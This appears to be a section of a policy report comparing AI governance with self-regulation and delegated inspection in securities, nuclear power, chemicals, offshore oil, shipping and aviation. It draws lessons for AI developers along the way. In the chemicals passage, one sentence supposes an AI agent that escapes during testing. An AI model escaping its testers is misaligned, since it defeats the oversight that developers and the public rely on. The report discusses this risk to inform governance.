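The Maloney Act overrode any conflicting federal law but did not mention antitrust, so the courts had to decide how far it protected the brokers. In 1963, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the securities laws did not fully exempt self-regulators from antitrust law. The case arose because the New York Stock Exchange had cut two Texas brokers off from a service they needed to compete.

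*United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975) concerned the NASD itself. The Justice Department had accused the association and its members of conspiring to prevent a resale market in mutual funds. Such an agreement would normally break antitrust law, but five of the Supreme Court's nine justices decided that the law did not apply, because the SEC supervised the association so thoroughly. The SEC approved the association's rules, could change them, and weighed their effect on competition. If courts could also punish members under antitrust law, firms might face conflicting demands.

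So the brokers' protection depended largely on the public supervisor. The engineers' society that lost its antitrust case three years later had also claimed to be protecting the public, but no federal agency had the power to approve or rewrite its ban on price competition. AI developers who want to agree on a slowdown would be in a much stronger legal position if a law allowed an agency to approve such agreements and reject any that mainly helped the companies.

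This protection can cost customers money. On the same day in 1975, in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, the Court used similar reasoning to shield the fixed commissions that members of the exchange charged small investors. Customers who cannot rely on antitrust law need the agency to be watchful.

### The pricing convention of the 1990s

The NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where firms called market makers stood ready to buy and sell shares. They profited from the spread, the gap between the price at which they bought and the higher price at which they sold. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition could have narrowed the spread to 12.5 cents a share. In August 1996 the SEC reported that market makers had been following a convention of quoting many stocks only in quarters, which kept the spread on those stocks at 25 cents or more. At that spread, an investor who bought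 1,000 shares and sold them straight away would have lost $250 instead of $125.

Market makers followed the convention in more than 80% of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier, and it also covered some stocks that traded at narrower spreads. Some market makers harassed firms that offered better prices, or refused to trade with them. The SEC found other abuses, including late reporting. In most of 1994, market makers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange.

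The NASD had known about the pricing convention since 1990. Members of its trading committee discussed it that June, and one called it an "ethic". The committee decided that it was an internal matter for a trade association. In 1992 a senior executive wrote a memo describing the convention and the pressure on firms that broke it, but NASD management did not investigate. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that odd eighths were missing from many stocks' prices and suggested that market makers were implicitly colluding. The NASD publicly denied this and sponsored research to discredit their work. In at least one contract with an outside economist, it kept the right to stop publication by paying $1,000.

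Part of the explanation is that market makers held a majority on the committees that wrote the association's rules and disciplined its members, so the people deciding whether to investigate would have lost money from narrower spreads. But the SEC was also at fault. Its staff had described similar problems in the over-the-counter market in 1963, including unreliable quotes and traders who shared customer information. The commission opened its formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after the economists' study, several lawsuits and press reports. In its 1996 report, the SEC admitted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

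Once the SEC began investigating, it used powers that no trade association or university has. It demanded records and reviewed thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls between traders. It then censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The NASD moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from the stock market and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. Antitrust law still applied because nobody had approved the convention, and the Justice Department brought a case against market makers in July 1996.

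It is hard to say how much the reforms helped investors, because undetected fraud never enters the statistics. But the share of Nasdaq trades reported late fell in 1995, after the NASD began to enforce the reporting deadline better, so the association could enforce its rules when it was under scrutiny. In 2005 the SEC again criticised the NASD's oversight of Nasdaq.

### Compulsory membership and the Alpine case

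At first, the law did not require brokers to join the NASD. In 1962 about 18% of registered firms were not members, so expulsion was a weaker threat than it is today. *Public Law 98-38* (U.S. Congress, 1983) closed most of this gap by requiring brokers to join a registered association unless they traded only on an exchange they belonged to. In 2007 the NASD combined with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) (Potter, *FINRA*). FINRA is the only such association, and the SEC (2023) has since narrowed the exemption for brokers who trade only on their own exchange.

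Compulsory membership made FINRA effective but also exposed it to legal attack, because a private body that can put a firm out of business looks a lot like a government. Alpine Securities, which FINRA wanted to expel over alleged violations including improper fees, argued that FINRA was unconstitutional whether it was private or part of the government. If it was private, Congress had given it public power without enough supervision, and if it was part of the government, its officers had not been properly appointed.

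In November 2024 a federal appeals court partly agreed. It thought Alpine would probably win on the first argument and barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* notes that the rest of FINRA's case against the firm could go ahead. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) says left FINRA's structure intact "at least for now". On the same day FINRA proposed rule changes to give firms time to seek SEC review before its most serious penalties take effect, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025).

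The court had restored something close to the original design. Under the 1938 Act, a member's appeal to the SEC automatically put a penalty on hold. This delay does little harm in a dispute over fees, but it could be dangerous in a dispute over releasing an AI model.

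## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry inspection with and without a regulator behind it

The stockbrokers' association could discipline its members because a federal law gave it that power. American nuclear and chemical companies set up private safety programmes without such a law, each after an accident at one company damaged the whole industry. Nuclear operators inspect one another, and a federal regulator can close a plant that ignores the results. At first the chemical companies assessed themselves, and nobody outside the industry enforced their codes.

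### Three Mile Island and INPO

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radioactivity escaped, but the accident turned many Americans against nuclear power. The presidential commission that investigated it wanted strict federal standards, and also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the electricity companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

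Before the accident, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself", officials told Joseph Rees for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history based on more than a hundred interviews. Afterwards, the companies realised that the worst-run plant in the country could end the business for all of them.

A detailed account of INPO's methods comes from the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, 26 companies then ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years:

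1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection.
2. The team spends two weeks at the plant. It watches the operators handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, training and the way staff correct mistakes. INPO avoids checklists, which encourage people to tick boxes.
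3. The inspectors spend a week writing their report, and sometimes another reviewing it with INPO's president.
4. The company says what it will do about each problem, and INPO follows up. INPO also shares useful lessons with other plants, without naming the site.

INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the 26 chief executives and tells them every site's grade.

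| Grade | Share of sites | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | INPO congratulates the plant at the conference dinner |
| 2 | 40–50% | Only the chief executives and site managers learn the grade |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | For a 4, the chief executive must explain the problems on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant shuts down |

Bad grades also cost money, because the companies' mutual insurer charges lower premiums to the plants with the best grades. The insurer expects its customers to belong to INPO and would probably drop a company that left. INPO also meets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

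INPO pays salaries that match the industry's, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, almost ten times what the American AI institute receives today. The companies it inspects fund it, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether it can be impartial. INPO has one advantage over the auditors in the White House accord on AI, because a company that dislikes its grade cannot hire another inspector.

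### When peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, ignored INPO for more than two years. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert records that INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984. A year later its inspectors listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in how staff did their work. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman, saying that standards were "unacceptably low" and would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

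In June 1986, by contrast, the NRC's annual report publicly described Peach Bottom's staff as well qualified, with a positive attitude to nuclear safety, according to Three Mile Island Alert. But the regulator also fined the company that month, and in July it told Congress that the plant was among the ten most hazardous in the country. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping, playing video games and having paper-ball fights on duty. The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order.

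Closing the plant did not immediately change Philadelphia Electric. In October 1987 INPO checked 23 drawings in one control room and found 22 out of date. In January 1988 Pate condemned the company's reorganisation plan because it left most of the same managers in charge. The company's president resigned in February and its chairman retired in April. The NRC allowed the plant to restart a year later.

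INPO had noticed the trouble 27 months before the shutdown but could not close the plant. The NRC could close it, but then needed a reliable judgement of whether the company had really changed, which INPO's experts helped to provide. The power to close the plant also gave the NRC a much larger penalty than a fine. It proposed a fine of $1.25 million, while estimates of what the shutdown cost the company range from about $250 million to $300 million, or about 200 to 240 times as much.

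INPO's secrecy encourages companies to be frank, but it also kept INPO's warnings from people who lived near the plant. In September 1988, Pennsylvania's governor ordered INPO and Philadelphia Electric to release their files, but the state gained access only five months later, through an agreement. The NRC has agreed to protect INPO's proprietary documents as far as the law allows (NRC, 2024), and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from a public interest group.

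### How much safer the plants became

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's president, James Ellis, gave the Oil Spill Commission in 2010. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91% and had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

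These are large improvements, but they were not all due to INPO, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Safer operation was also profitable, so companies had good reason to follow INPO's advice even if they cared little about safety. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs at 91% of capacity instead of 63% produces about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $74 million at an illustrative price of $30 each.

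The most important figure, the number of core meltdowns, is also the least informative. No American power reactor has had one since 1979, although in 1985 an NRC commissioner said that his agency put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50. American reactors ran for some 3,000 reactor-years between 1979 and 2010, and a record of no meltdowns over that period is still compatible with a true rate of one per 1,000 reactor-years. There was also a very near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant.

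Critics doubted that the regulator behind INPO was strong. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that his agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 2008 the NRC responded with a mild finding to another episode of sleeping at Peach Bottom, this time by security guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* objects that managers knew of the practice and tolerated it both times. The NRC (2026) put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, but its internal review gave the agency a red rating for its completion of routine inspections that year. The reactors' high grades are less reliable if inspectors missed visits.

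### The international version

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe and made nuclear operators everywhere depend on one another's competence. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams of experienced operators to review plants in other countries and keeps their reports confidential. Governments made their own agreement, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. Each member must have a regulator and regularly report on its safety work to the other members, who question it at a meeting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* is one of these reports.

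The Convention on Nuclear Safety does not provide for international inspectors or penalties. If a WANO team found problems as serious as those at Peach Bottom, it could not ask an international regulator to close the plant. Only the national regulator could do that, and it might be weak or too close to the operator. Before the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan had joined the convention and the plant's owner belonged to WANO. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later blamed the accident on collusion among the government, the regulators and the company.

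The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) began to review plants more often after Fukushima. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to hold older plants to stricter safety aims as well, but in 2015 the convention's members could not agree and issued a non-binding declaration instead. Governments accept questions about their reactors more readily than orders, and the international AI body that 20 leaders proposed in September would probably meet the same resistance.

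### Bhopal and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. By 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had some version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

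American chemical companies shared a bad reputation, since most people did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the proportion of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, customers and neighbours.

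The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose the amount and the method. It could redesign a chemical process or use less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes.

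In *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Cunningham identified collective action problems in the programme early on. A member benefited from the industry's better reputation whether or not it spent money on cleaner plants, so it could leave the spending to others. The codes could also make a careless company look careful.

### What the members did

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested this with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 American chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. To account for differences in toxicity, they gave more weight to chemicals with lower thresholds for emergency spill reporting, so a pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000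 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's pollution each year with the amount they estimated for a plant of its size and type.

King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began to clean up faster, while members continued at about their old pace. They suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

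The slower improvement is less certain because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record. But that comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have reported their pollution more thoroughly at the start. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make members improve faster. The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted pollution in those years, so anyone who looked only at members could have credited Responsible Care with progress that non-members made too.

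Later researchers also had to account for differences between companies that join a programme and those that do not. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did this using factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not have directly affected a plant's pollution. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

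The results for accidents were more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counted workplace accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave 0.66 per 100, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

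One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion injures the company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary codes work best where they help companies do something that already benefits them. This also fits INPO, whose inspections helped reactors produce more electricity.

### Outside certification

The industry reformed the programme after this criticism. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005 every member had to have an outside body certify its management system. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that the more successful programmes often use outside checks, and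 that effective ones also discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

Certification alone seems to have added little. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after the change, at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a small benefit. But these certificates have the same limit as the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI, since a company can follow its management system faithfully while its plant keeps polluting.

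The Responsible Care programme continues. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 facilities with outside audits and reports that members have cut their hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, nobody can tell how much of that cut the programme caused.

### The federal rules of the 1990s

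The US government meanwhile made some similar practices compulsory. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, issued its process safety rule in 1992. It applies to a plant that holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. The company must analyze what could go wrong and update that analysis at least every five years. It must also maintain its equipment, review changes before making them, and audit itself every three years. If an incident could reasonably have caused a catastrophe, the company must start investigating within 48 hours, even if nobody was hurt. California's definition of a critical AI safety incident largely excludes such near misses.

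The Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1996 with a rule to protect people outside the plant. Companies had to estimate the worst possible release, list their accidents over the previous five years, plan their emergency response and submit the plan to the agency. Both rules apply to any company with enough of a covered chemical, whereas Responsible Care covered only about 160 of some 1,500 companies in 1996, although those 160 owned about a third of the plants.

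The rules required a safety system but could not guarantee a good one. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Federal investigators found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded low rates of personal injury, which reflect falls and sprains, instead of controlling the hazards that cause explosions. BP had considered replacing the dangerous equipment in 2002 but kept it, partly to save money. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting how rarely its chatbot gives offensive answers when the larger danger is an agent that escapes during testing.

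### Offshore oil

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main lobby group, published a voluntary guide to offshore safety management in 1993, long before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. When federal regulators tried to require every offshore company to have a complete safety system, the API opposed them for years.

Several of the same companies worked under stricter rules elsewhere. After explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to write a "safety case" for each installation, showing that they had identified and controlled its hazards. From 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Other differences may explain part of the gap, but the Oil Spill Commission thought it showed that regulation and company culture mattered more than the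 nature of the work.

The API also wrote technical standards that the government often copied into its regulations. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", meaning rules that almost every operator could already meet. At the time of the disaster, federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a deepwater well or testing the cement. Halliburton's cement for the Deepwater Horizon's well had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. The well blew out on 20 April 2010, and 11 workers died.

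In October 2010 the government adopted a rule that made the API's 1993 guide compulsory. Regulators could act within six months because the practice was already written down and they only had to require it. That is a good argument for writing voluntary AI standards now, even weak ones. But the industry had also had 17 years to influence what the law would contain.

The commission also wanted the industry to create a body like INPO, separate from the API because a lobby group could not credibly inspect its own members. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said it should be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The industry opened its Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the API. Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers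 on Self-Regulation* argued that the commission's support for British safety cases left too much to the oil companies.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power after 1979 in that an accident at one company can bring new laws and public anger on all of them, as the July breach of Hugging Face began to do. AI also has even fewer leading developers than the 26 companies whose chief executives met in INPO's private room. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) draws on nuclear power, civil aviation and other industries to argue that AI needs industry standards, national regulation and international governance together.

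*Mission critical* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that AI has no perfect analogue. Nuclear power differs in several ways that made INPO's work easier. American electricity companies mostly sold power in their own territories, at state-approved prices. A company could lend an engineer to another's badly run plant without losing customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and one of them might gain from another's accident if the public believed its own model was safer.

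Inspectors on loan from a rival would also learn how the company they inspect trains its models. Oil companies raised a similar objection to copying INPO, because their techniques vary more than those of nuclear plants. An AI inspection body could rely on permanent staff instead, if it paid as well as INPO does.

INPO also had a mature science to work with. The country had many reactors of a few known designs, so inspectors could compare this year's automatic shutdowns with last year's and with those at other plants. Frontier models change much faster than reactors. If inspections came every two years, a developer could train, release and replace several models between visits. The NRC can also close a reactor because it stays in one place, but a regulator can't do the same to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

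King and Lenox attribute part of INPO's success to what Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the NRC's power to act against a company that ignored its peers. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no such regulator behind it in the United States. If it found a frontier developer as badly run as Peach Bottom, it could tell California's attorney general. But the state's maximum fine per violation is slightly less than the fine the NRC proposed for Philadelphia Electric, and no American regulator has the general power to order an AI developer to stop.

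## Shipping and aviation: common rules between states, and inspection handed to private bodies

Unlike reactors, ships and airliners cross borders every day, so governments that distrust one another have had to agree on safety rules for them. Governments have also handed much of the inspection to private bodies, with mixed results.

### Ships graded for insurers

In the eighteenth century, the insurers who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London had to price the risk of ships they had never seen. In 1760 they formed a society to inspect ships and publish separate grades for hull and equipment. This society, now called Lloyd's Register, was the first classification society, a private body that writes technical rules for ships and checks whether the ships meet them.

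Shipowners disliked the insurers' grades and started a rival register in 1799. The two registers competed until both were nearly bankrupt, then merged in 1834, with owners, merchants and insurers sharing control. Owners came to choose and pay the society that inspected their ships. The White House accord has the same arrangement for AI auditors.

Grading did not stop owners from overloading their ships. An owner who had insured an old ship for more than it was worth could profit if it sank. Samuel Plimsoll, a British member of parliament, campaigned for a load line, a mark on the hull that the water must not cover. Parliament made the line compulsory in 1876 but let each owner decide where to paint it. The law did not fix its position until 1890, using tables that Lloyd's Register had worked out. Britain extended its load line to foreign ships using its ports in 1906, and governments agreed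 on an international one in 1930. California's SB 53 is roughly comparable to the 1876 law, since it makes developers publish a safety framework but lets them choose the thresholds.

About 1,500 people died when the Titanic sank in April 1912. Its lifeboats had room for fewer than 1,200 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, but that was more room than British law required. The law set the number of boats by the size of the ship, but its top category began at 10,000 tons and the Titanic measured 46,000. In January 1914, thirteen countries agreed on the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which required lifeboat places for everyone. The First World War kept it from taking effect as planned, and governments have replaced it four times, most recently in 1974. Under the 1974 version, technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough members object, so an update doesn't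 have to wait for every parliament to approve it.

### Countries that compete for ships

SOLAS relies mainly on the flag state, the country where the owner has registered the ship, to enforce its rules. Owners can choose that country, and many countries will register a ship that has no other connection with them. Suppose meeting the safety rules costs $300,000 a year. A country that never checks can charge $50,000 for registration and still leave the owner $250,000 better off. The stricter country loses the ship and the fee without making shipping any safer.

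Many of these countries have few inspectors of their own, so they authorise classification societies to inspect ships and issue certificates for them. The same private company may then grade a ship for its insurer and certify it for a government, and the shipowner pays for both.

The Maltese-flagged tanker Erika, certified by the Italian classification society RINA, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. French courts convicted RINA, along with the oil company Total and others, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. The same liability for careless certificates would give AI auditors a reason to be strict, even with clients that could replace them.

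### Inspection in port

An earlier spill off the same coast, from the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz in 1978, led European governments to stop relying on the flag state. In January 1982, fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports against SOLAS and other existing conventions and to share the results. The memorandum was not a treaty and created no new safety standards. The authorities gave ships from countries outside the conventions no better treatment, so a country gained little by staying out.

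An inspector usually starts by checking the ship's certificates and looking over the ship. Maritime Cyprus' *Loss Prevention* (2025) explains that a more detailed inspection requires "clear grounds", such as evidence of faulty equipment or a crew that does not know essential safety procedures. If the defects are serious, the port detains the ship until the owner has fixed them. For a ship that earns $20,000 a day, a week's detention costs $140,000 before repairs. Ports can also ban a ship they have detained repeatedly.

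Ports cannot thoroughly inspect every ship, so they concentrate on the riskiest. A ship's risk profile depends on its type, age and record, and on the records of its operator, its flag state and the private society that certified it. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, ordinary ones about once a year, and low-risk ones every two to three years. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag state has a good record and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

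The Paris MoU sorts flag states into white, grey and black lists, using three years of results and only those flags with at least 30 inspections. These figures come from Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026):

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
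| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | Black |

The limits for the lists are based on a standard detention rate of 7%, with a margin for chance. At that rate, Panama's 5,731 inspections would produce about 401 detentions, but chance could easily move that number to anywhere between 369 and 433. A flag with that many inspections goes on the white list if it has fewer detentions than this range, on the black list if it has more, and on the grey list if its number is within the range. The standard is generous, since the average rate over the three years was about 4%.

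The ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5% of inspections and 20% of detentions, so a flag's record helps inspectors find bad ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the three largest registers open to foreign owners, are all on the white list. They have a commercial reason to stay there, because a bad listing brings their customers more inspections.

Ports in the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found at least one defect in 60% of them. They detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships. The detention rate was 4.18%, compared with 3.89% in 2017 and 2.99% in 2019. The Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any one kind of defect. The rate overstates the share of ships that are dangerous, because inspectors seek out the worst ships.

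Asian and Pacific ports, including those of China, Japan and Russia, have a similar agreement. Its members made a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, and their detention rate fell again, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. World Ports' *Tokyo MOU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* repeats Tokyo MOU's view that the accident rate has also fallen, and that the strong correlation between the two rates proves the system works. The correlation doesn't prove this, because newer ships and better navigation could have lowered both rates.

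The ports also publish a record for each private society with at least 60 inspections over three years, and IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* explains that these records feed into ships' risk profiles. Clients of a lenient society therefore face more inspections. This has not solved the problem. In 2025, the Paris MoU blamed more serious defects on the societies than in previous years and saw a measurable decline in the quality of some of them.

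Owners can still evade port inspection. The Paris MoU warns of ships with false flags and forged certificates, and of possibly substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port.

### How countries came to trust each other's aircraft

In late 1944, while the Second World War was still being fought, 52 countries met in Chicago to agree on rules for civil aviation. The Soviet Union stayed away and did not join until 1970. The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe how it works in a chapter of the collection on global governance from Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI:

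1. ICAO's Council, made up of 36 member states, or its full Assembly raises a safety problem.
2. A panel of technical experts, who do not represent their governments, drafts a standard.
3. A 19-member commission reviews the draft, and the Council adopts it by a two-thirds majority.
4. Members have three months to object. Unless most of them do, the standard takes effect four months after its adoption.
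5. Each government writes the standard into its own law or tells ICAO how its rules will differ.

ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors examine a country's aviation laws and regulations, and ICAO publishes any significant safety concerns. ICAO cannot punish anyone, but its members can refuse airlines access to their airports. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023. The European Union instead bans individual airlines.

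Under this system, ICAO members accept each other's certificates if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards, because an airliner that flies to 40 countries could not practically go through 40 separate approvals. The United States and the European Union go further and accept many of each other's technical findings. Each saves the cost of repeating the other's work, and each has a reason not to refuse the other's aircraft, because the other could retaliate.

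ICAO has had much less success with aircraft emissions. The EU grew impatient with its slow progress and created its own scheme. China and Russia declined to join the voluntary first phase of ICAO's compromise, arguing that the targets would unfairly penalise developing countries. Every country benefits from fewer crashes, but a limit on emissions costs some countries more than others. An agreement to slow AI development would probably be closer to the emissions case, since a pause would favour the United States and a ceiling would favour China.

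### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has delegated some of its approval work to the industry for more than 50 years, and most other aviation regulators do the same. Under a programme that began in 2005, a manufacturer can have a unit of its own employees check designs on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do this work. The agency intended to delegate checks of routine, well-understood designs and to check novel or critical ones itself.

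Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the air, but MCAS relied on only one of them, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct any malfunction, although most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

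The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, describes several occasions when a warning should have reached the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. The rules did not require them to tell the agency, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

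In 2013, one of these representatives agreed with a plan not to present MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that a new function would mean higher costs, more checks and more pilot training. In 2016, another asked what would happen if a faulty sensor triggered the software repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address the concern, and the representative did not pass it on. The FAA approved the plane in March 2017.

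On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

### What the inquiries found

The FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's, to review its approval of the 737 MAX. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that the FAA had at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans. The FAA later delegated more of the work, including the safety documents on MCAS.

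Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, only 24 of them engineers. The office had to handle the approvals the FAA had not delegated and supervise Boeing's unit, across five families of aircraft. Some of the engineers were new and had little experience of aircraft safety. The panel believed that FAA involvement in approving MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

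During development, Boeing changed MCAS to work at low speeds as well, but it did not update its safety assessment, because it considered high speeds the critical case. Descriptions of the software were scattered across several documents, so even a diligent FAA engineer would have struggled to understand it. The panel nevertheless concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved.

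Some employees also felt pressure from their employer. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of responding employees who represented the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. The committee blamed regulatory capture and described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. One party wrote the committee's report, but the international panel, which included FAA staff, also found signs of undue pressure.

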